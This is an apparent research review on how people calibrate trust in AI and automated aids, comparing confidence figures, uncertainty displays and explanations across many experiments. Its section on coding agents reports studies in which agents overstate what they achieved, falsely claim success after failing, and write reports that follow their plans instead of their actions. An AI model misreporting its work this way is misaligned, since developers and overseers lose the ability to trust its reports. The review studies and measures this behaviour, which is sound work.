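A single confidence percentage suits a language model's answer less well than a classifier's single label, because the answer may contain a dozen claims, some much more doubtful than others. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested whether more detailed uncertainty information helps. The 192 participants, none of whom worked in medicine, answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions with help from a language model, GPT-4o mini, which was right on four and wrong on four. Participants could also follow links in the answers or search the web.

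All participants saw the same answers, but only three of the four groups saw the model's uncertainty. One group saw a bar with a single percentage for the whole answer. Another saw a diagram that linked the main claim to the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage (the relation level). The third saw words highlighted in red, with a darker shade for less probable words, based on token probabilities.

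| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed when AI was right | Agreed when AI was wrong | Agreed overall | Accuracy | Confidence in own answer (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 52% | 67% | 66% | 4.25 |
| Whole answer | 77% | 55% | 66% | 62% | 4.09 |
| Each argument | 82% | 52% | 67% | 65% | 3.96 |
| Each word | 89% | 57% | 73% | 65% | 4.16 |

Highlighting words significantly increased overall agreement with the AI. Agreement rose by about six points both when the AI was right and when it was wrong, so the highlighting did not help people tell which answers to accept, and accuracy stayed the same. Most words in a fluent answer are probable and have little or no red behind them, which readers may have taken as a sign that the claims were true.

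The diagram of arguments instead affected how much participants checked the AI's answers. Those who saw it clicked links for 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group without uncertainty information, and searched the web for 25% instead of 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues warn that people may treat such a display as a substitute for checking outside sources. However, participants who saw the diagram targeted their searches better, searching for 34% of the questions the AI got wrong and 16% of those it got right. The group without uncertainty information showed no significant difference between the two. Much of the reduction in searching therefore seems to have been for questions the AI answered correctly, where it did no harm.

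The percentage for the whole answer didn't significantly change agreement and didn't reduce checking. The percentage and the diagram both lowered people's confidence in their own answers. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between any of the groups.

The three displays differed in more than their level of detail, so the experiment can't show that detail itself caused the effects. The highlighting used token probabilities while the other two used the model's stated confidence, and coloured text, a diagram and a bar also look very different. Villavicencio and colleagues argue, reasonably, that each level of detail needs its own method in practice. They also left the confidence values uncalibrated to reflect what people would see from such a model, so better calibrated values might have helped more.

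Better figures alone might not have raised accuracy, because many participants couldn't find the errors when they looked for them. One participant reported checking carefully through web searches and being very confident in the answers, but got only half of them right, the same score they would have got by accepting every answer from the AI.

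## What a likelihood figure leaves unexplained

An operator who knows that an aid is right 90% of the time knows how many errors to expect. The figure doesn't show what causes the errors, when they are most likely, what other answers the aid considered or what it will do next. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) summarises Lee and See's theory as saying that well-calibrated trust depends on accurate information about a system's performance, process and purpose. A likelihood figure covers only performance, and the missing information matters if it would change what the operator does.

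### Two aids with the same figure

Suppose an aid names the object in a camera image, choosing from many possible answers. Out of 100 images, ten of them foggy, the aid is right on 90 and an operator working alone is right on 80. One version of the aid makes its ten errors at random. A fog-prone version gets every foggy image wrong and every clear image right. The table shows the number of correct decisions, assuming that fog doesn't affect the operator's own accuracy.

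| Operator's policy | Aid that errs at random | Fog-prone aid |
|---|---|---|
| Always work alone | 80 | 80 |
| Always accept the aid's answer | 90 | 90 |
| Accept in clear air, work alone in fog | 89 | 98 |

An operator who knows only the 90% figure should accept every answer, and will be right 90 times out of 100 with either aid. An operator who knows that one aid fails in fog can judge the foggy images alone, and will be right 98 times with that aid, on all 90 clear images and eight of the ten foggy ones. Wrongly believing that an aid fails in fog would do little harm. If its errors are random, the aid gets nine of the ten foggy images right, while an operator working alone gets eight.

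The benefit shrinks if fog also makes the operator less accurate. An operator who is right half the time in fog would be right 95 times overall instead of 98. The example also needs more than two possible answers. With only two, an operator who knew that the aid was always wrong in fog could reverse its answer and be right every time.

But the operator could also reach 98 without knowing the reason, given an accurate confidence rating for each case. The rating would be 100% in clear air and 0% in fog, so it would fall below the operator's own chance of being right exactly when the operator should take over. It might even be a better guide than the reason, since it could also fall in conditions that nobody has yet recognised as a problem. When the operator only has to decide whether to accept a single answer, knowing the reason adds nothing to an accurate confidence rating.

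### What accurate confidence leaves out

A likelihood figure doesn't show the cause of the uncertainty, which operators and their supervisors need to know for other decisions, such as what to repair. An aid's confidence might fall to 40% because of fog, a dirty lens or an object unlike any in its training data. The operator should wait for the fog to lift, clean the lens or identify the object by eye, but the figure is the same in all three cases. Knowing the cause also helps people prepare. The aid gives a confidence rating only once a case arises, but a supervisor who knows that fog causes the errors can check tomorrow's forecast and bring in extra staff if fog is expected.

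A figure may also become inaccurate when conditions change. If the share of foggy images rises from 10% to 30%, an operator who still believes the 90% figure and accepts every answer will be right 70% of the time. One who knows about the fog will be right 94% of the time. An operator with confidence ratings would again do as well, as long as the ratings stayed accurate.

Smoke would be a harder test. If the developers never tried the aid in smoke, they don't know whether its ratings are accurate there, and the aid might be confident and wrong, like the classifier that labelled a squirrel a cat. Someone who knows that fog causes errors by hiding the outlines of objects has reason to expect the same from smoke before any errors occur, though that expectation could be wrong.

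Suppose an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks in many steps, has a 95% chance of finishing a job. The user can't tell from that figure whether the agent will delete old files along the way, or which step is most likely to fail. The user might object to a step even if the plan were certain to succeed, so an accurate probability of success still can't replace a description of the plan.

### Uncertainty about what a request refers to

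An aid can also be unsure what the operator wants. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) studied this with a puzzle in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*. A human helper sees a target pattern of four blocks and tells an AI which pieces to place. The AI can see all 24 pieces, many of them alike, but not the target. If the helper asks for the pink spiral piece and two pieces fit that description, the AI might be 50% confident in its choice. The helper could add a detail to show which piece they mean, but would first need to know that two pieces fit.

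Poelitz and colleagues showed 210 people recordings of such conversations and asked them to take the helper's place and decide whether to accept each placement or step in. They split the participants into five groups, which saw the same placements with different information.

| Information shown | Correct placements accepted | Wrong placements accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% |
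| Message and a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| Description, with doubt expressed about some wrong placements | 74% | 36% |
| Description, with doubt expressed when the model was uncertain | 60% | 50% |
| Original message and a view of the AI's board | 65% | 30% |

With only the original message, participants couldn't tell right placements from wrong ones. The precise description gave no likelihood but still helped them reject wrong placements, because they could compare the piece with the one they wanted. The AI couldn't make that comparison because it didn't know which piece they wanted.

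Expressions of doubt helped further when the researchers attached them to about half of the wrong placements and none of the correct ones. To do this, they used the correct answers, which a working system wouldn't have. When the model's own uncertainty determined where the doubt appeared, participants did worse than with the description alone. The gap between the acceptance rates for correct and wrong placements fell from about 22 percentage points to 10. The model's uncertainty was no better than chance at separating correct from wrong placements in this study, so adding it made a useful description less helpful.

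In tests of GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, the models' stated uncertainty also failed to reflect an important kind of ambiguity. It rose with the error rate when instructions were vaguer, but hardly changed when look-alike pieces were added, even though the error rate rose from 19% to 50%. The models often chose a wrong piece almost as confidently as they had chosen the right one, instead of dividing their confidence among the similar pieces.

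Each model asked for clarification after only some instructions when working from images, with rates ranging from 4% to 17%. A question such as "Do you mean the light pink spiral or the dark one?" reveals the uncertainty and shows the helper how to remove it. Participants judged recordings and got no reply when they chose to step in, so the results don't show how well they would have resolved the confusion.

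### Explaining why a detector errs

Explaining a detector's errors can change how people react to them. Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) reported three studies using the camouflaged-soldier task described earlier in *The role of trust in automation reliance*. The students initially considered the automated detector trustworthy. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable versions, unless the researchers had explained why it might err.

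Luo and colleagues quote the explanation that the detector responds to shapes humans often take, and that other things, such as shading from a tree, sometimes take a similar shape. Students who knew this trusted and relied on the detector more, but Dzindolet and colleagues add that this happened "even when the trust was unwarranted".

Whether the higher trust was warranted therefore depended on the detector's reliability. The explanation countered an excessive reaction to a few errors when the detector was reliable, but made people more willing to follow bad advice when it was not. It makes an error easier to understand but does not indicate how often such errors happen, because it is equally true of a detector that mistakes one shadow in 100 for a soldier and one that mistakes every second shadow. It also accounts only for false alarms, not for the soldiers that the detector missed.

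Students could have used the explanation selectively, by looking again whenever the detector sounded in a picture with tree shadows. But their reliance increased even on untrustworthy detectors, which suggests that many took the explanation as general reassurance. Adding error rates might have prevented this. A student who knew that half of all alerts in shaded pictures were false, compared with one in 20 elsewhere, would have known when to look again and how much doing so mattered.

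Explanations can also make automation more comfortable to use. Luo and colleagues describe experiments by Koo and colleagues in which automated cars gave drivers the reason for braking, such as a hazard ahead. Drivers felt less anxious and more in control, but this doesn't establish that they became better at judging when to intervene.

### Options, probabilities and expected scores

Another approach is to show the alternatives the automation considered. Luo, Du and colleagues observe in *Enhancing Transparency in Human-autonomy Teaming via the Option-centric Rationale Display* that research on transparency had mostly focused on likelihood information. They borrowed from design rationale, a method for recording why designers chose one option over others.

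They tested the idea with a game called Treasure Hunter, in which a player uncovers a map of 16 squares to find a gold bar worth 500 points. The player loses 10 points for each new square and 100 for falling into a pit. Meeting a monster called a wumpus takes away 1,000 points and ends the game. The player detects a breeze next to a pit and a stench next to the wumpus. From these clues, an automated assistant works out whether each square within reach must, might or can't contain a pit or the wumpus. It then assigns probabilities to the possible outcomes and recommends a square with the highest expected score.

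For example, a square might hold a pit but can't hold the wumpus. The assistant gives a pit, the gold and an empty square a one-third chance each:

expected score = 1/3 × (−100) + 1/3 × 500 + 1/3 × 0 = 133

For a square that couldn't hold either danger, the assistant calculated a 50% chance of gold and an expected score of 250. The display listed these probabilities and scores for all the available squares, so players could see why the assistant recommended the safe square. Without the display, they saw only a red star on the recommended square.

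In the later, fuller experiment by Luo and colleagues, each participant played five maps with the display and five without, in an order that varied between participants. They rated their trust in the assistant from 1 to 9 after each map. The analysis covers 28 of the 34 participants, because the software failed for four and the researchers excluded two as outliers.

Average trust rose over the five maps to about 8 with the display, but didn't change significantly without it, ending at about 6.8. Participants also accepted more recommendations with the display, although acceptance was close to 100% throughout.

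The evidence on performance is inconsistent. Luo and colleagues state that the display had no significant effect on scores, but the statistics they give are identical to those for acceptance, which was significant. This looks like a copying error, and it prevents readers from checking the result. In a separate comparison described in their earlier report, different people used each version, and the display raised scores. Luo, Du and Yang (2020) also reported in *Enhancing autonomy transparency* that higher trust led people to accept more recommendations and so to score higher.

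High trust was appropriate in this game because the assistant, playing by itself, scored about 91% as much as a player who could see the whole map. But with an assistant this good, anything that raised trust, including empty praise, would look like better calibration. To show that the display improves calibration, an experiment would also need to show that it lowers trust in a poor assistant. Luo and colleagues recognise that the display needs testing with less capable automation.

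The probabilities on the display were also inaccurate, because the assistant treated every outcome it couldn't rule out as equally likely. At the start of a map where both neighbouring squares were safe, it would have given each a 50% chance of containing the gold. But the researchers had chosen only test maps where the gold was not next to the starting square, so the true chance was zero. The error probably did little harm, since the assistant still ranked safe squares above dangerous ones. Trust rose even though some of the numbers were wrong, so the rise isn't evidence that participants had found the display accurate.

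The experiment also doesn't show that reasons work better than likelihood information. It compared a bare recommendation with a display that added a list of options, the probability of each outcome and the expected scores all at once. Any of these additions could have raised trust. Separating their effects would require at least one more version, showing the red star with only the probability that it marked the best move.

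Luo and colleagues suggest why reasons might have mattered here. In an earlier threat-detection experiment, trust rose with experience whether or not the aid showed its confidence. They propose that people could understand that simple aid without help, but the treasure-hunting assistant's strategy was hard to work out from its recommendations alone. If so, reasons would be most useful when the operator can't easily infer them from what the automation does.

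### The case for a simple figure

An operator can read "90%" at a glance, but a pilot or driver may not have time to read an explanation such as a table of options and outcomes. Lee and See note that people are guided by trust when automation is too complex for them to understand fully, and a short explanation can't remove that complexity.

Even an exact explanation can confuse people. *Transparent by Design, Usable in Practice?*, a 2026 usability study of a product-recommendation chatbot, found that the "Why this ranking?" explanation was the most serious problem for users. It showed the values the system had used, but expressed them as penalties for each product's shortcomings. Users coped better with a chart of how well each product matched their needs. Their satisfaction with the chatbot remained high, so a satisfaction survey alone could have missed the problem.

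People can also check a likelihood figure against outcomes without knowing how the aid works. If an aid's stated reliability is 90% and it makes 25 errors in 100 cases, the figure is almost certainly wrong for that setting. Some explanations allow a similar check. "This aid fails in fog" implies that errors are more common in foggy images than in clear ones, and a few dozen cases of each could show whether that is true.

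Some explanations are hard to test. Suppose an aid recommends a treatment and gives the patient's age as the main reason. The treatment may succeed even if age had no influence on the recommendation, so a good outcome doesn't confirm the reason. A false but plausible reason can therefore go unnoticed for a long time, and an operator who believes it may follow the aid in cases where a likelihood figure alone would have prompted a check.

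Language models increase this risk because they can produce a fluent explanation for almost any answer. *ADEPTS* (2025), a framework for designing AI agents, distinguishes an agent's explanations in words from those obtained by inspecting its internal components. An explanation in words is more output from the same model, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite earlier research in which models' stated reasoning differed from the process that produced their answers.

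### Reports that AI agents write about their own work

Coding agents edit files and run commands for software developers, then write a report of what they did. Developers who hand over a long task often read this report instead of following each step. The agent's software keeps a log of its actions, so researchers can check many of the report's claims even when they can't check the agent's reasons.

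Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 reports with the records of the work. In 37% of the reports, the records contradicted or didn't support at least one claim. They also classified 339 claims from cases where a user had objected and the agent had admitted the problem. Of these, 69% overstated what the agent had achieved, and 12% gave an unsupported cause or an incorrect technical rule. These shares could differ for errors that no user noticed.

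An agent that tried to repair a database with missing tables reported that its new code ensured the tables would exist. The code discarded every instruction because each one began with a comment, and the user discovered this when the same errors came back. Another agent, investigating why an audio player was silent, stated as fact that one component was to blame, although no test had isolated that component. A developer who believed the explanation could have spent hours replacing a part that worked.

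Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, identified 16,118 episodes in which developers corrected a coding agent or objected to what it had done. The agent had misreported its own work in 23% of them. The rate of these episodes fell over time, but the share that involved misreporting grew.

Reports also leave out most of what agents do. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that a report mentioned about 9% of the agent's actions on average. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims, so reports inevitably left out a lot. They were about equally sparse whether or not a developer later had to correct the code, so a sparse report isn't a useful warning sign.

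The same study compared the reports with the agents' plans. On average, agents dropped 28% of the steps they had planned. When they followed the plan, their reports tended to match what they had done. The further they departed from it, the more their reports resembled the plan rather than what they had done. A developer may therefore find that the report agrees with the plan even though the agent did something else. The comparison used broad types of action, such as reading files and running commands, so it doesn't establish that particular sentences in the reports were false.

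Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used the same public collection of sessions as Yang and colleagues, and more than a quarter of the sessions that Tang and colleagues analysed also came from it. Most of that collection comes from agents built on Claude models in early 2026, so the percentages in these three studies may not hold for other or newer agents.

A likelihood figure calculated from a report can be wrong for the same reasons as the report. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, tested whether language models could identify agents that claimed success after failing. In some types of task, agents falsely claimed success in 45% to 48% of their failures, compared with 3% in another type. On these tasks, no AI judge had an AUROC above 0.65, where 0.5 is chance, while a simple program that classified the text by its words reached 0.83. The judges gave too much weight to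 confident closing language and too little to whether the agent had made the required changes.

Checking each claim against the log works much better. Yang and colleagues built a detector that does this using GPT-6 Astra and their list of common errors. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. When the researchers simply asked the same model to look for unfaithful claims, it found only 60% of them, and 79% of its alarms were correct.

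Yang and colleagues also recommend that agents state the conditions of each test and what remains unchecked. One agent had tested a plugin with a simulated version of the program it was meant to work with, then told the user that it should start normally. The plugin froze on the user's next attempt. If the agent had reported that the simulated test had passed but that nobody had tried the real program, the user would have known what to check, which a likelihood figure of 80% could not have shown. Yang and colleagues have not yet tested whether such reports lead developers to better decisions.

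## Experiments that set confidence against reasons

Operators can learn things from reasons that a likelihood figure leaves out, but they don't necessarily make better decisions as a result. Several groups of researchers have therefore studied reasons and confidence ratings in the same task. Reasons have mostly helped more than confidence ratings in experiments on controlling unmanned vehicles, but in research on AI advice they have often added no benefit.

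### Three levels of transparency

Transparency here means showing how the automation reached its advice. Many experiments on it use a model that Chen and colleagues proposed at the US Army Research Laboratory in 2014. The model builds on Endsley's account of how people keep track of a situation by perceiving what is there, understanding it and predicting what will happen next. *System Transparency in Shared Autonomy* summarises the model's three matching levels. Level 1 shows the automation's current state, goals and plans, level 2 shows its reasoning and limitations, and level 3 shows what it expects to happen, including the probability of success or failure.

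Suppose a planner recommends sending a boat to search a bay. At level 1, the display shows the boat, its route and the goal of the search. At level 2, it adds that the planner prioritized low fuel use and that the boat uses the least fuel. At level 3, it adds that the boat should arrive in 12 minutes, although fog might slow it down.

Uncertainty therefore belongs to level 3, where it is shown in addition to the reasons. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments and found that all of them added information cumulatively. If people do best with the fullest display, such an experiment can't show whether the reasons or the likelihood information helped them.

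Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, asked people to direct a mixed team of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an automated agent recommended a best and a second-best plan. Each participant worked with three versions of the agent, which revealed different amounts of information about their advice. Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020), in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, used a similar task in which people defended a base. In both experiments, people used the agent's advice more accurately when the agent was more transparent.

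The agents in this research also expressed uncertainty about the surroundings, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed. *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming* discusses two such studies and found that transparency improved performance, usability and trust, but that showing uncertainty could harm usability and trust. Unlike a confidence rating, a warning about fog concerns one input, so the operator still has to work out whether the recommendation would hold in thick fog.

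### Choosing a vehicle for a mission

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) varied reasons and confidence separately. For each of 200 missions, 131 students chose between two vehicles. An aid recommended one, and the student had 25 seconds to accept it or choose the other. The better choice depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could spot the vehicle, on how much each factor mattered for the mission, and on conditions such as rain along the route. The aid was right 75% of the time, and students learned after each mission whether it had been right.

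Every student completed 100 missions with a basic display and 100 with a transparent one. The basic display showed only how the aid weighted the three criteria. The transparent display added bar charts of the aid's score for each vehicle on each criterion. It also showed which conditions the aid had taken into account and how much it had added or subtracted for each.

About half of the students (67) also saw whether the aid was "somewhat" or "highly" confident, and knew that these words meant 60% and 90% confidence. The ratings were accurate, since in every 100 missions the aid was right in 30 of the 50 it rated "somewhat" and 45 of the 50 it rated "highly".

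| Display | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | d′ | All choices correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no confidence | 85% | 72% | 1.79 | 82% |
| Basic, with confidence | 87% | 72% | 1.83 | 83% |
| Transparent, no confidence | 91% | 73% | 2.18 | 87% |
| Transparent, with confidence | 91% | 73% | 2.13 | 87% |

The last column follows from the first two and the aid's reliability. The transparent display led students to accept more correct advice and raised their d′, which here measures how well they told the better vehicle from the worse one. With this display, they also decided about a second faster on average, reported less workload, and rated their trust and the system's usability higher, but they still accepted more than a quarter of the wrong recommendations. Confidence ratings had no significant overall effect on any of these measures.

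Students accepted 91% of correct advice when the aid was highly confident and 87% when it was somewhat confident. They rejected 64% of wrong advice at the higher rating and 74% at the lower one. The ratings changed how often students accepted advice, but did not make them better at telling good advice from bad at either level. Students also took longer and reported more workload when the aid was less confident.

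The ratings could have helped more than they did. Students were right in about 83% of practice missions without the aid. At that rate, someone who accepted every highly confident recommendation and judged the rest alone would have been right in 45 of the 50 highly confident missions and 41 or 42 of the other 50, or about 87 in 100. Students with the transparent display matched that. With the basic display, students were right in only about 43 of the 50 highly confident missions, because they overruled too many correct recommendations. People in the image-classification experiments were similarly reluctant to defer.

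The experiment was also better at detecting an effect of transparency than one of confidence. Each student used both displays, but the comparison for confidence was between different students, whose d′ varied widely. The average difference in d′ between the groups was close to zero, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.3 either way. If the students' errors were unrelated to the aid's, perfect use of the confidence ratings would have raised d′ by only about 0.2. Confidence ratings are therefore unlikely to have helped as much as transparency did, but a small benefit is possible.

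Tatasciore and colleagues warn that the transparent display made students more inclined to agree with the aid. In this task, that was an improvement, because students with the basic display were not inclined enough to agree. When an aid is right three times in four and both kinds of error are equally bad, it is best to lean towards agreeing with it. By the cutoff formula given earlier, students should have leaned by about 0.6 standard deviations with the basic display and 0.5 with the transparent one, but they leaned by only 0.25 and 0.39. The same shift could be harmful if accepting a bad recommendation did far more damage than refusing a good one.

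The transparent display exposed the aid's mistakes, which real displays may not do. Whenever the aid was wrong, it had overlooked a condition or miscalculated its effect, so the condition's symbol was missing from the chart or the number beside it didn't match the one on the map. The researchers also put harmless slips into 10% of the correct recommendations, so that students couldn't treat every slip as proof of bad advice. Real automation can be wrong because of a faulty sensor or a poor model, and then every displayed step may look sound.

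Surprisingly, then, students rejected no more of the wrong advice, and the whole gain came from accepting more of the correct advice. Seeing a calculation that matched the map may have reassured students about good recommendations they would otherwise have overruled. They may also have skimmed the charts and missed the slips.

### Further tests of transparency

An earlier experiment by Gegoff and colleagues (2023) combined reasons with a stated reliability. Participants did a similar vehicle task and were told before each block of missions how reliable the aid would be. As Tatasciore and colleagues describe it, people rejected more correct advice from the less reliable aid, and transparency reduced these rejections. Transparency also helped them reject wrong advice, but only in the low-reliability blocks. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people who expected the aid to be right didn't examine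 its reasons closely enough.

This suggests that a low figure could prompt people to look, and the reasons could then help them see what is wrong. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this with case-by-case confidence and found no evidence for it. When the aid was only somewhat confident, students rejected 74% of wrong advice with the basic display and 75% with the transparent one. A warning that covers a whole block may change how people work more than a label that changes from one mission to the next, but no experiment has compared the two directly.

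*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) reports two more experiments, with 73 and 88 students and an aid that was right 80% of the time. In both, transparency again led students to accept more correct advice, but d′ didn't differ significantly overall. The paper also pools these results with four earlier experiments from the same line of work. Across all six, transparency increased d′, trust and acceptance of correct advice, and reduced decision time and workload, but it didn't increase rejection of wrong advice.

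The benefit of the transparent display seems to depend on practice. In the larger of the two new experiments, students with the transparent display did no better than those with the basic one in the first block of 50 missions, but in the third and last block they had a higher d′ and decided faster. Students may need time to learn where to look in a display that shows so much, so a short experiment could miss the benefit.

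In one part of each experiment, students could choose the display for each mission. They chose the transparent display for only about 41% of missions, mostly those that seemed difficult. They decided no more accurately than when they had no choice, although the researchers had expected people who asked for reasons to read them more carefully. In the larger experiment, 21 of the 88 students never asked for the transparent display. Students didn't have to wait for the extra information, so the effort of reading it was probably enough to put them off.

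Transparency made decisions worse in an experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues (2021), also on managing unmanned vehicles. People with a more transparent agent rejected less of its wrong advice and were worse at telling good advice from bad. *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust* describes an experiment by Hussein and colleagues, with a simulated swarm of drones, that found the opposite. People whose trust was based on the swarm's reliability relied on it more, while people whose trust was based on its transparency correctly rejected more of its actions.

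In a review of 17 experiments, Van de Merwe and colleagues found that transparency tended to improve performance when people responded to proposals or supervised automation and could step in. The benefit was less clear in the six experiments where people only monitored the automation. Workload increased in only two experiments. But 12 of the 17 used students or other non-experts, and the samples ranged from 10 to 176 people.

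A meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues (2023) also found benefits to accuracy and speed. Pharmer and colleagues' summary of it describes the effect on accuracy as large in one passage and small to medium in another, so it is better evidence of a benefit than of its size. Sargent and colleagues counted confidence ratings as one form of transparency, alongside raw data and instructions about the algorithm, so their overall result can't show whether reasons work better than confidence ratings.

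### Steering a ship

Pharmer and colleagues studied both kinds of information with Caskade, an aid that advises which way to turn to avoid another ship. Participants were taught that a ship that has to give way should pass behind the other one, usually by turning right. An earlier version of Caskade considered only safety and efficiency. Students often refused its advice to turn left, although that was sometimes the safer choice.

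The researchers then made the collision rules a third factor in the algorithm and told 72 students which factors it weighed. When Caskade was right, the students followed 61% of its advice to turn left, compared with 48% in the earlier study. For turns in either direction, compliance rose from 66% to 72%. Students who know that an aid takes a rule into account can infer that there was a strong reason for advice that breaks it. Otherwise, they may assume that the aid doesn't include the rule.

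This is weak evidence for the value of reasons, because it compares separate studies and the algorithm changed along with the instructions. The new algorithm's advice may simply have been easier to accept. A fairer test would give two groups the same algorithm and tell only one of them how it works.

The paper's introduction gives different figures for the earlier study, with compliance of 71% overall and 63% for left turns. If those are the right figures for comparison, compliance hardly changed. Pharmer and colleagues conclude in one place that the new version improved safety and in another that it didn't. The clearest encouraging sign is that students followed 68% of Caskade's wrong recommendations, compared with 85% before, but this too is a comparison between studies.

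People also can't tell from a list of factors when an aid is likely to fail. *Supporting Artificial Social Intelligence With Theory of Mind* describes an experiment by Talone in which some participants learned during training how a robot's performance varied with its surroundings, including which materials affected it. These participants were more likely to rely on the robot appropriately, and to agree with it about whether a target was present when none of those materials were around. Like a warning that an aid fails in fog, this information helps people identify which cases need checking.

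Pharmer and colleagues tested confidence again in a second experiment, which had a proper comparison group. All 56 students learned which factors Caskade weighed, and half also saw a rating of its confidence in each recommendation. The ratings made no significant difference to compliance, safety or trust. Students who saw them followed 75% of the advice to turn, compared with 72% for the others. When that advice was wrong, they followed 61% of it, compared with 51%. This second difference is the opposite of what useful ratings would produce, but it could easily be chance in a sample of this size.

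However, the ratings ran only from 65% to 80%, while accuracy ran from 59% on the hardest problems to 100% on the easiest. A student who saw a rating of 77% could learn only from experience that such advice was always right. The ratings also followed the difficulty of the problem, which students may have been able to judge for themselves. The experiment shows that a narrow, badly calibrated rating added nothing to an explanation people already had, but not that confidence ratings are ineffective in general.

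### Explanations of AI advice

Two well-known studies made researchers doubt that explanations improve decisions with AI. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) had people predict whether others earned more than a certain income. Confidence scores helped participants match their trust to the AI's accuracy in each case, but explanations of each prediction didn't. Neither made the final predictions more accurate. Zhang and colleagues argued that better-matched trust improves decisions only if the person knows enough to correct the AI's errors.

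Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. People with AI advice did better than either people or the AI alone. Adding explanations to the AI's answer and confidence didn't improve performance further, but it made people more likely to accept the answer whether it was right or wrong. This is almost the reverse of the vehicle selection results, where reasons helped and confidence didn't.

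Newer experiments have used language models, which can write explanations tailored to each case. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people reviewed an AI's verdicts on eight claims, such as one about whether a windmill could ever generate as much energy as was used to build it. For each claim, participants either used the AI's verdict or asked for more research. Everyone saw the AI's certainty as a percentage and could open the two documents it had based its verdict on. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, and another read an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain.

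| Information shown | Correct verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | Opened all documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty only | 73% | 36% | 83% |
| Certainty and reasons for the verdict | 76% | 39% | 57% |
| Certainty and reasons for the uncertainty | 71% | 32% | 55% |

Neither explanation significantly changed how often people used correct or wrong verdicts. The certainty figure did affect their choices, and they used 63% of verdicts with high certainty and 47% of those with low certainty. But Warren and colleagues had chosen the claims so that certainty and correctness varied independently, which meant that following the figure could not help anyone in this experiment pick out the errors.

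Explanations reduced how much people read, apparently without making their choices worse. Participants seem to have used the explanations as summaries, and some spotted faults in the AI's logic that way. Warren and colleagues conclude that access to the documents was the key to good decisions, and participants named the documents more often than any other source of information. That conclusion is plausible, but every group had the documents, so the experiment can't show how people would have done without them. Access to the documents may also have hidden a benefit of explanations, because people who can check the facts themselves need explanations less.

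Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that explanations had no benefit in one kind of task and a large benefit in another. They first tested 27 people on visual puzzles that involve working out the missing panel in a grid of shapes. Each participant answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation. Accuracy rose from 37% to 50% after the AI's answer, but participants' confidence in their own answers did not rise. The explanation then raised their confidence without improving their accuracy, which was 49%.

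A second study compared separate groups of 20 people on puzzles that the AI got right 60% of the time. People working alone were right 25% of the time, and those with AI support 54% to 61%. People shown explanations or probabilities were not significantly more accurate than those shown only the AI's answer. People given probabilities corrected 38% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 16% for those given written explanations, but the differences between groups fell just short of significance. These two groups also saw answers from different AI models, which could have contributed to the gap.

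Participants didn't make full use of the probabilities when deciding which of the AI's answers to accept. Cohen and colleagues calculated that accuracy in the group shown probabilities would have risen from about 61% to 70% if the system had used the AI's answer whenever its top two probabilities were far enough apart, and the person's answer otherwise.

In the third study, 80 people answered logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. The AI was again right 60% of the time.

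| Support | Correct AI answers accepted | Wrong AI answers corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 63% | 28% | 49% |
| With probabilities | 55% | 35% | 47% |
| With an expert's explanation | 68% | 36% | 56% |
| With the AI's explanation | 89% | 48% | 73% |

People who saw AI-written explanations were 24 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the answer alone, and they were the only group to do better than the AI alone. A reader can follow a written argument about a logic question and may find its flaw, or may learn how to approach the question even if the argument reaches the wrong conclusion. A verbal description of a pattern of shapes is harder to compare with the pattern. The expert explanations, which Cohen and colleagues took from Bansal's study, led to lower accuracy and were rated less clear. Whether reasons help may therefore depend as much on how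 well they are written as on the task.

The result needs replicating, since each group had only 20 people, who each answered ten questions. The test statistics that Cohen and colleagues give for correcting wrong answers are identical to those for accuracy, which suggests a copying error. But Cohen and colleagues also compared the groups' accuracy in pairs, and the advantage of the AI's explanation was large in every comparison.

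A wider review by Raees and Papangelis lists explanations based on examples, explanations based on the features of a case, and displays of uncertainty as having no effect on appropriate reliance, though it cites only one study for uncertainty. Methods that made people think harder, such as cognitive forcing, had better results. Cognitive forcing includes asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer. This fits the finding from vehicle selection that people can accept advice even when an error is plainly visible.

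### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in whether people could check the reasons. In the vehicle task, they could compare each number in the aid's calculation with a number on the map. In the logic task, they could test the argument against the question. Both studies found a benefit. The visual puzzles were so hard for people that they had little basis for judging an explanation, and explanations added nothing. The fact-checking study fits this pattern less well, because people could compare the explanations with the documents, but the group without explanations had the same documents.

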